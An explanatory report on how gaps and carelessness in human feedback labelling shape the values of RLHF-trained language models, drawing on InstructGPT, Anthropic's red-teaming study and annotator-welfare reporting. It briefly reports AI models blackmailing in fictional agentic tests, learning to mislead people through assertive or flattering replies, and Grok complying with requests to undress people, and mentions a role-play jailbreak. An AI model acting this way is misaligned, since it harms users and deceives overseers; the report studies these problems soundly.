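# What humans avoid labelling, and how the gaps shape the values AI models learn

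## How human feedback trains a model, and what counts as a gap

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In post-training, its developers turn that predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The *RLHF Book Full Text*, an online textbook on the second stage, illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and other topics. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

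Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a central method of post-training. Developers pay people, called annotators, to write, compare or rate model outputs. In RLHF, annotators pick the better of two replies, and a separate model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the original model to produce replies that the separate model scores highly. Through this process, human judgements of good and bad, including moral ones, shape the original model.

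People avoid or hurry through some of the material a model will encounter in use because it is dull, revolting, dangerous to test or illegal to possess. A labelling gap is a kind of input or output that human feedback covers thinly, carelessly or not at all for a systematic reason like these. Labels lost to a software fault are not a labelling gap, because the fault is unrelated to what was being labelled.

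### From a judgement to a behaviour

The standard method dates from 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's three steps, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators.

The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, which were replies that annotators had written themselves, for about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends to a model). Annotators then ranked between four and nine model-written replies from best to worst on a set of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a judgment on every pair of replies, from six pairs for four replies to 36 for nine. These judgments are called preference data. They have a practical advantage over demonstrations because, according to Lambert in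 *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert adds that the winning reply is often just the better of those on offer, so both replies in a pair may be wrong.

From the comparisons the team trained a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

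P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. This means the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

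Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average misfit between its predictions and the recorded choices across all pairs. The misfit for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. In the example, the misfit is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

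A pair that nobody judged adds nothing to that average. The finished reward model will still score any text, including text unlike anything an annotator read. Where judgements are missing, the score is a guess. The labelling gap is hidden because the score is a single number that doesn't show whether it is based on a thousand comparisons or none.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model under training wrote replies to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each reply, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring replies more likely. The team also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from the version trained on demonstrations, because a model optimised too hard against an imperfect reward model learns to produce replies that score well only because of the reward model's errors. Evaluators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with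 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. A modest amount of human judgement therefore had a large effect, and whatever the annotators got wrong or left out can have a large effect too.

By 2023, RLHF had become the main way of preparing language models for release, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed its faults in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separated problems that better practice could ease from problems that would remain in any form of RLHF. The first group includes carelessness. Annotators lose interest, run out of time and tire of material that can be emotionally demanding, and because buyers often pay per example, annotators have an incentive to cut corners. The second group includes the difficulty of judging hard work. In one experiment the paper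 cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

Casper and colleagues describe a case in which annotators could not see the task properly. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from annotators who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learnt to move between the annotators' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike in the images. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect as a restricted view. An annotator who looks away from a repellent reply halfway through is in much the same position as one who could see only half of it.

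The survey's simple formal model is less suited to describing avoidance. It treats each sampled example x as receiving feedback y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human and ε is random noise. Carelessness can be treated roughly as noise, but the equation cannot represent an annotator's refusal to look at an example, because every x gets a y. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the model departs from reality in several ways.

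### How much of the work machines do in 2026

At some steps of training, annotators no longer supply most of the signal. The *RLHF Book Full Text* describes RLHF as one of several parts of post-training. The newest part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't need a person to judge each reply. A program checks whether a mathematics answer is right or whether code runs, and the result is the reward. Developers also use AI feedback, in which another model judges the replies, usually against written principles.

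Models have replaced people to different degrees at each step. According to the textbook, models have largely taken over writing demonstrations, since the stronger ones write better answers than most people can at scale. For comparisons, academic studies find model-made preference data about as good as human data, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still create the tests and establish the true answers. There isn't enough public information to calculate an overall percentage, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

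Company documents confirm that people remain involved. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic says it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. For its September model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and lists synthetic data from other models and user feedback among the sources of training data. OpenAI includes material from human trainers in the data for GPT-5.6. In the system card for the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes gains in alignment to changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of replies during reinforcement learning.

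Spending on human input has risen. Mercor recruits professionals to produce and grade training data. According to a financial document relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour by October.

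The work that money buys has changed. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, because a program can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Researchers call these criteria a rubric. *C2* (2026), a paper on reward models, notes that rubrics now supply the reward in open-ended subjects and that most methods take them from human annotators or from companies' proprietary models. The trade report 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes the same shift in the Chinese market, from tagging data to building tasks, simulated environments and automatic checkers.

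People can therefore avoid a subject when they write the rubric, before any replies are graded. If the rubric has no line about cruelty, a machine grading with it will not penalise cruelty, however many replies it grades. Automatic checks also need care. 硅星人Pro also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and that 59.4% of 138 problems examined had material faults. No program can check questions of value, such as whether a reply to a suicidal user was kind or whether a refusal was justified, so developers must rely on people, on models that apply written principles, or on some undisclosed mixture of the two.

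### Where avoidance enters

Avoidance can enter at five points: prompts nobody writes, topics nobody picks, items annotators skip, items they judge carelessly, and labels developers later discard. The InstructGPT paper is old but still useful here because it records choices that companies now seldom publish. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of RLHF.

Annotators can't label a prompt that nobody has written. InstructGPT's prompts came from its annotators and from customers who tried early versions of the model in a public test interface. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators flag replies that contained sexual or violent content, encouraged self-harm or terrorism, or gave harmful advice. These categories were too rare in the customers' prompts for the team to find statistically significant differences between its models.

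When annotators or their employers choose the topics, some get left out. For its first model, the InstructGPT team asked annotators to invent arbitrary tasks and keep them diverse. Other developers have let annotators talk to a model about anything they liked. This freedom lets ordinary annotators avoid unpleasant topics, and Casper and colleagues worry that it would also let a malicious annotator plant bad examples. In their view, the examples should ideally resemble what the model will encounter in use, with extra weight on those that are difficult for the reward model, but free conversation doesn't guarantee either. Developers also choose which subjects to buy data on, and according to Lambert, mathematics and coding are in such demand that annotators must be booked weeks ahead.

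Skipping is the most visible form of avoidance. OpenAI sensibly told its annotators to skip any input where the task was very unclear. But annotators have to judge what is unclear, and an unpleasant request may seem less clear than a pleasant one to somebody who would rather not think it through. Unless annotators have to give a reason for skipping, researchers can't tell from the skip itself whether it came from confusion or revulsion.

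An item judged without care is harder to detect because its label looks normal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that judgements vary with fatigue, instructions, expertise and interface design. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people also answer when they have no preference. Some interfaces make this worse. Lambert describes early work that used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which had no midpoint, so annotators with no preference still had to pick a side. The developers then reduced each answer to A or B, which gave an arbitrary choice the same weight as a strong preference.

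Finally, developers throw labels away. Lambert expects them to discard a larger share of the early batches in a data contract for poor quality. Discarding labels can change the moral judgments in the data that remains. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The InstructGPT annotators at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the output, so the team replaced the question with narrower ones about sexual content, violence and insults to protected groups. The team also removed prompts that contained personal information, because a model might otherwise learn customers' private details.

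The motives behind these omissions differ:

- Tedium: the work is long or repetitive, and the pay is the same whether or not the annotator reads closely.
- Danger: finding out whether an output is harmful could itself hurt someone, as with instructions for a weapon.
- Disgust: the material is revolting or distressing to look at.
- Legal exposure: writing, holding or sending the material could be a crime or a breach of contract, as with child sexual abuse material (CSAM).
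- Discomfort: the judgement embarrasses the annotator, or demands a stand on a question that the annotator would rather leave alone.

Different motives for avoidance usually affect different stages of labelling. Tedium mostly lowers the quality of the labels annotators do supply, while the law tends to keep items from reaching annotators at all. Disgust can affect almost any stage, from choosing topics to skipping individual items.

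### Why the pattern of missing labels matters

Every large dataset has gaps, and many of them do little damage. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when, given the recorded data, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If the chance still depends on that value, the data are "missing not at random". Severity labels, for example, are missing not at random if annotators skip items because the items are severe.

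In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 items are mild and 100 are severe. Annotators skip 5% of the mild items and 60% of the severe ones, leaving 855 mild labels and 40 severe labels. The severe share falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the same 105 omissions had been spread evenly across the items, about 90 severe labels would have remained and the share would still be 10%. The completion rate is 89.5% in both cases, so a developer who looks only at that rate cannot tell them apart. Collecting 10,000 items with the same skipping habits would still give a severe share of about 4.5%.

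If the developer knows the skip rates, it can restore the balance by counting each severe label two and a half times, so that the 40 labels stand for all 100 severe items. This works only if the 40 labelled items resemble the 60 that were skipped. Suppose that 40 of the 100 severe items are much worse than the rest, and that annotators skip 36 of those 40 but only 24 of the other 60. The overall skip rate for severe items is still 60%, and 40 labels still remain, but only four of them cover the worst items. After reweighting, the worst items appear to make up 10% of the severe group, when their true share is 40%. To discover the error, somebody would have to judge a sample of the items that annotators skipped.

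Reward models are sensitive to such distortions. A reward model must give each reply a single score, and when recorded choices conflict, the scores that fit best depend on the mix of comparisons in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts this with a preference model, which compares two replies and predicts which one a person would choose, without scoring either alone. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, a preference model would not depend on the mix. With finite data, its accuracy on any kind of comparison still depends on how many comparisons of that kind the data contains. Switching to a preference model would therefore reduce the problem but would not supply the 60 missing labels.

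### What fills a gap, and who should close it

A model has to respond in some way when a user raises a subject that annotators avoided. On one view, if annotators reward honesty and punish cruelty in many ordinary conversations, the model learns those values in general and applies them even to cases that annotators couldn't bear to read. On the other view, feedback shapes behaviour mainly near the examples it covers, and behaviour elsewhere depends on pretraining and chance. The InstructGPT objective shows how that could happen. If a reward model gives all replies to some kind of prompt about the same score, little remains to guide training on those prompts except the penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour.

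Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted as agents with tools. Anthropic believes that the behaviour came largely from pretraining and that the alignment data, nearly all of it from chats without tools, failed to override it. Training on careful advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas reduced such misconduct, even though those conversations looked little like the tests.

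The two views affect a practical dispute about who should supply the missing judgements. Some researchers would give the work to machines, which can grade revolting or tedious material all day without distress, but a machine judge learnt from people's data and may have the same gaps. Others would keep human judges and give those who handle the worst material better pay, psychological support and legal protection. A small number of well-protected people might be enough if values extend reliably to cases nobody has judged, but otherwise people or machines have to look at nearly everything.

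## What disgust, distress and discomfort keep out of the data

A developer can try to spare annotators upsetting material by letting them choose their own topics or skip whatever they would rather not read. Anthropic did both in a project it published in 2022. The chatbots it tested are long obsolete, but its account is unusually detailed and covers both the harmful subjects people chose and the ones they rarely chose.

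### A red team free to choose its subjects

The project was an early exercise in red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave badly to find and fix its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 of these attempts, called attacks. Most workers (307) came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations.

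In each attack, a worker wrote a short description of their plan and then tried to get a chatbot to say something harmful, usually over one to four exchanges. The chatbot gave two replies at every turn, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The team did not define "harmful", so workers applied their own standards.

Anthropic used the picks from 17,739 attacks on a single 52-billion-parameter model as preference data to train a reward model for harmlessness. It then used that reward model to train safer chatbots with RLHF. By choosing a subject, workers therefore also decided which harms would appear in the reward model's training data.

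Workers had almost complete freedom to choose their topics. Anthropic gave them a few examples but required none, and told them to stay within their own risk tolerance. Anyone who found a subject distressing, or merely unpleasant, could avoid it.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects their tastes and aversions. They averaged some 620 attacks each, while the other 270 or so workers averaged fewer than 30.

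To find out what the attacks were about, the team randomly sampled 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter model with a simple safety prompt and 500 on an RLHF model of the same size. Three reviewers read each transcript and could give it up to two of 20 topic tags. They saw a preview first and could skip the transcript.

The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying and harassment. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers also often used the tag "Other".

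### Why some subjects were rare

The counts are weak evidence of what disgusts people. The team did not record why a worker passed over a subject, and although most people would find child abuse harder to dwell on than cheating, several other explanations fit the same numbers.

Workers may not have thought of some subjects. The models' training data included Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious programs. Few people find code disgusting, so disgust cannot explain that absence. The researchers suspect that more expert workers, or an extra line in the instructions, might have produced such attacks. Anthropic's staff also succeeded by asking the chatbot to play a malevolent character, a trick absent from the crowdworkers' data.

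The task's design also favoured some subjects. Anthropic asked workers to make the chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and an insult is the most obvious way to do that. Insults were also quick to produce. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter, changing only the target and the letter. On Mechanical Turk, where workers were paid per set, this raised their hourly earnings. A few prolific workers using such a template could have inflated the count for offensive language even if nobody avoided the subject of child abuse.

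Some harmful topics are also rare in real use. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a detector for harmful text. Only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled involved self-harm. If crowdworkers imitate the requests they imagine users making, rare requests will also be rare among their attacks.

But red teamers invent their attacks and don't have to match real traffic, and subjects ranked differently in OpenAI's traffic. In one random sample, sexual content of all kinds, including ordinary erotica, made up 1.49% of texts, sexual content involving minors 0.24%, and hateful content 0.17%. The sample probably contained only about 6,000 texts, so the gap between the last two figures is roughly four texts, but sexual content as a whole leads hateful content by too much to dismiss. User requests are therefore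 a poor explanation for why hate speech and discrimination led Anthropic's counts.

The review may also have hidden some of the worst material. If a reviewer skipped a preview that mentioned child abuse, the transcript might have gone untagged or been passed to a less squeamish colleague. The paper's description of the review doesn't include the number of skips. The two-tag limit would also have lost information about any attack that combined three subjects.

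The counts show that the data included few examples on some of the most serious subjects, but they don't show how much of this was due to avoidance. A reward model trained on the data has too few examples either way, but the cause matters to a developer who wants to fill the gap. A better list of topics would help workers who lacked ideas, while workers who felt revulsion might refuse the list or go through it half-heartedly. A developer could tell these cases apart by assigning topics at random, letting workers decline on full pay, and counting the refusals for each topic.

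### What the work does to people

Interviews give better grounds for expecting avoidance, although they concern people rather than datasets. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderate online content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). They then tested their conclusions in workshops with 14 people. Red teamers were a minority throughout, with nine in the survey and seven in the interviews.

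Some participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a state of constant alertness that lasted long after exposure. One could no longer watch programmes or listen to stories that involved crimes against children or severe violence. On average, though, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people with more weekly exposure (a correlation of 0.36) and among those who worked longer without a break (0.43). These correlations are moderate, and the researchers recruited their small sample through contacts and referrals. People who had already quit because of the material would be hard to reach that way, so the survey could understate the harm.

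Red teaming can cause guilt as well as the distress of exposure, because red teamers often have to think up the kind of material that moderators only read. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn their language and took it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code or witnessing others do so. They found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about having made the model produce something harmful. A conscientious red teamer therefore has a reason to hold back on the worst subjects, even after agreeing to work on them.

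Another interviewee liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them. If that reaction is common, people will be more reluctant to write vile prompts than to judge the replies, so the gap will be widest at the first stage of data collection.

The workshop participants strongly agreed that the work causes psychological and physical symptoms, but moral injury was among the challenges they endorsed least. However, only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so their answers are weak evidence against a claim about red teamers.

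Being cruel to a machine can be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and they still had a weaker response when she communicated only by text. Much red teaming of chatbots also happens through text.

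There is still little empirical research on how red teaming affects red teamers psychologically, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes. Pendse and colleagues attribute symptoms to red teamers that repeat the list in AURA almost word for word, so the two papers probably draw on the same interviews.

Anthropic's workers gave a much happier account. After every ten review tasks, or about 100 conversations, the company asked reviewers to rate their feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very") in an optional survey. The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work. The averages come from 49 responses by 15 people, and anyone who quit before the tenth task would not have received the survey.

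Working conditions could explain most of the difference between the two accounts, which Pendse and colleagues treat as in tension. Anthropic's reviewers could skip anything, and its red team could choose its subjects. In AURA, 61% of those surveyed spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such content, much of which they had not chosen. If Anthropic's workers stayed cheerful because they could avoid the worst subjects, those subjects may be missing from its data for the same reason.

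### When a contractor withdraws

Avoidance can happen all at once when the company that employs the annotators gives up the work. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, to train a detector of toxic content that it later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, draws on internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Around three dozen people in three teams covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

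All four interviewees said that the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Sama said that therapists were available at any time, but the workers said that counselling was rare because of pressure to be productive.

Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, for reasons that are in dispute. That month it had also begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and a billing document lists some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said it withdrew after its East African staff raised concerns about requests for illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. The workers said managers told them that Sama did not want to expose them to dangerous material again, and that TIME's article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook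 had prompted the decision. The article appeared three days before Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work would end.

Distress, legal exposure and bad publicity were all present, but the documents don't show which was decisive. A few managers ended the supply of labels on three of the subjects people least like to read about. OpenAI does not disclose its outsourcers, so outsiders cannot tell whether another firm completed the work.

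Not all of the workers were glad to stop labelling explicit material. Most moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for that material, which came on top of a basic salary of about $170, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was a way to provide for their families.

### Whether annotators could decline

OpenAI told TIME it had understood that Sama's workers could opt out of any work without penalty. This matches what Markov and colleagues describe for the company's moderation data. Counsellors vetted the annotators, who learnt about the risks before they agreed to take part and could opt out at any point. The paper does not name the vendors that supplied the annotators.

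A Sama worker who used the formal right to ask for milder material would presumably have lost the $70 bonus, which made up nearly 30% of basic monthly income. Perrigo doesn't report whether any worker tried.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employees known as tutors label the outputs of its chatbot Grok. In September 2025 Business Insider published interviews with more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve of them had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse content, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Many had signed agreements that acknowledged the risk of exposure. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025) explains that the agreements covered general annotation as well as adult projects, because explicit requests could turn up anywhere. A worker who refused every adult project could still encounter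 the material. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* relays one worker's account of quitting because of it.

xAI's rules on skipping changed during 2025. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, report that the company had at first advised several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. In the spring employees received a waiver that asked them to pledge to work with such content. Human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with it. By the summer the advice to skip had gone, and one employee said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. The article does not report what happened to an employee who refused to sign.

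xAI's first rule assumed that a skipped subject is a subject the model never learns. This is only partly true. A model may already have learnt to produce sexual material in pretraining, and in that case skipping removes the chance to teach it when to refuse. The effect of labelling depends on the label. If annotators reward an accurate picture of a naked body, they teach the model to make more of them. If they mark down every picture that undresses a real person without consent, they teach it to decline.

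One person who worked on Grok's image generator estimated that, from the spring of 2025, it complied with about 90% of the requests they encountered to undress someone. This is a single person's estimate, and xAI was also deliberately loosening its restrictions, so it can't isolate the effect of the skipping rule. But it does show that years of caution elsewhere in the industry did not make Grok routinely refuse such requests.

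### The right to skip and what it selects

Letting annotators refuse material protects them, but it also changes what the model learns. Where workers pick the topics, as at Anthropic, each refusal removes comparisons from the reward model's training data. Where the developer picks the items, refusals have less influence on the mix of subjects. Markov and colleagues used an early version of their detector to search real traffic for texts that were probably harmful or hard to classify, and sent those to annotators. This raised the share of self-harm texts in the selected data from 0.09% to 1.85%. Annotators' distaste could not affect which texts the search selected, but they still had to read them.

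Reading and labelling real traffic greatly improved the detector. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a version trained on public and synthetic examples scored 0.09 for self-harm on real traffic. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised the score to 0.62. The score for sexual content, which is far more common, rose from 0.73 to 0.94. A detector is a simpler system than a chatbot, but the result indicates how much worse a model can perform on a rare and painful subject when nobody labels realistic examples of it.

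Opt-outs also change who does the judging. Suppose ten annotators, rating the harm of a reply from 0 to 4, would give it 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 2.6. If the three who would rate it 4 opt out because they cannot bear to read it, the average of the remaining seven is 2.0. The dataset looks complete because the item still has a label, but the reply appears milder than the full group would have judged it.

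The numbers are invented, but annotators do disagree this much. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on how successful an attack had been and got 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Markov and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists judged hate speech systematically differently from crowdworkers. People from the groups targeted by hateful content may recognise it best and also suffer most from reading it. One red teamer in AURA wanted such people on the team, but warned that repeated exposure to insults about themselves could have a long-term effect on them.

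Removing annotators' right to refuse would be a bad remedy because it would hurt them and because reluctant annotators are likely to produce poor labels. An interviewee in AURA said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud [their] judgment", and a survey respondent reported feeling less empathy and compassion. Both changes matter in people whose job is to judge how much harm a text does. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teamers' expertise is effective only while they keep their agency. Their concern is too much automation, but making a topic compulsory also takes away agency.

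Time pressure adds to the problem. Three Sama employees said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them well over 1,000 words long. At 250 passages, a worker has just over two minutes for each, about half the time most adults need to read 1,000 words. Sama put the figure at 70 passages, which would leave nearly eight minutes for each. Some passages needed careful thought. One worker asked OpenAI how to label an explicit story in which it was unclear whether a character had consented, and the document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

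None of these sources compares the accuracy of willing and unwilling annotators, so the claim that forced exposure produces worse labels rests on testimony and what is known about the conditions. The claim is still plausible, and if it is true, forcing annotators to continue may not fill the gaps that refusals would leave. A developer who records refusals can count the items that nobody judged and look for other ways to cover them, but has no such count when a frightened or numb annotator clicks through the same items.

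## What tedium does to the labels that are collected

Boredom can have the same effect as distress, because the quickest way to finish a dull task is to pick an answer and move on. A developer who counts labels will then see full coverage, even though annotators barely read the material.

### From boredom to a learnt preference

Survey researchers call it satisficing when people give an answer just good enough to finish the task. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators under time pressure may do the same, relying on rules of thumb or superficial features.

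Payment per task encourages shortcuts like the insult template that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers who help train language models are not paid for their own training, meetings or breaks. One spent two unpaid hours preparing for a project that never started. On those terms, annotators lose earnings when they study long guidelines.

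A labeller who rushes a comparison of two long replies may judge them by how long, confident or friendly they look, instead of checking facts and following arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed replies that were assertive, wordy or flattering.

The reward model is trained only on the replies and the annotator's choice, without the reason for it. If hurried annotators often choose the longer reply, length predicts their choices, so training raises the scores of long replies whether or not anybody values length. Similarly, on a moral question, the reward model may learn to score a confident verdict above a hesitant one, even though no annotator meant to express a view about confidence.

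Few projects publish the logs that would show annotators' attention fading. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) published them for a small project in which three students judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the three gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which the researchers read as a sign that they were labelling without much thought. The decline is not visible in the overall figure of 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by the usual convention.

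Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but they sped up most while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off. A developer who flagged only unusually fast work, a common precaution, could have missed the problem.

Tedium was probably not the only cause. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Tests and deadlines spread the work out during the later batches. The near-perfect agreement might also mean that the students conferred, although the software hid their labels from each other.

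### Answers without opinions

Even attentive annotators sometimes have no opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds, which they illustrate with scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same reply on different occasions:

- Non-attitude: the annotator has no real preference but answers anyway. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
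- Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive.
- Measurement artefact: the score reflects confusion or inattention. A reply that merely repeated the user's words received 47 and 1.
- Genuine preference: the annotator has a real attitude, though it may still be unsettled. A reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection received 63 and 85.

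Tedium should mainly produce non-attitudes and artefacts. It could also make constructed preferences cruder, since a tired annotator considers fewer features before choosing.

The researchers looked for conflicting scores in two public datasets, PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. They counted a conflict when one person's scores for two closely matched items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because some of the matched prompts differed in severity and deserved different scores.

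Forty-four of the PRISM conflicts involved exactly the same prompt and reply. The team classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57% of these conflicts, not 57% of all labels. The classification also depended on the content. A conflict over a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives little basis for a preference, so the paper's finding that generic content produces non-attitudes is close to true by definition. Someone whose scores for a greeting vary widely might still reliably prefer it to an insult, and most preference data records choices of that kind.

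The PluriHarms results are more worrying because they concern judgements of harm. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but in 7.9% of cases the annotator rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points. There were only seven pairs, so a few unusual wordings could have changed these percentages substantially.

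### What happens when developers filter out inconsistent annotators

The obvious remedy is to drop unreliable annotators. To identify them, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings within the theme were as scattered as a random selection, and a lower ratio means they were more uniform.

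Annotators with below-median ratios rated content as more harmful than the others did, by an average of 13.19 points out of 100. Because the two groups are equal in size, filtering one out shifts the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points, rather than the full 13.19 points given in the paper's summary.

The paper also reports that majority verdicts on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, but it doesn't explain how this figure follows from the counts in its appendix. The appendix describes simulations that drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Votes of five can be close, so some verdicts might flip after any change in the pool of annotators. The result still shows that the choice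 of which annotators to keep can change which requests a developer treats as harmful.

Filtering can remove good judgement along with bad. An annotator who gives 95 to every prompt about animal cruelty has a low ratio, while one who rates teasing a cat differently from torturing it may have a higher one, so the filter can penalise people for drawing distinctions. It also keeps anyone who misreads the instructions the same way every time. Constructed preferences carry some information about what people care about, and the researchers accept that strict filtering may discard valid answers. They leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

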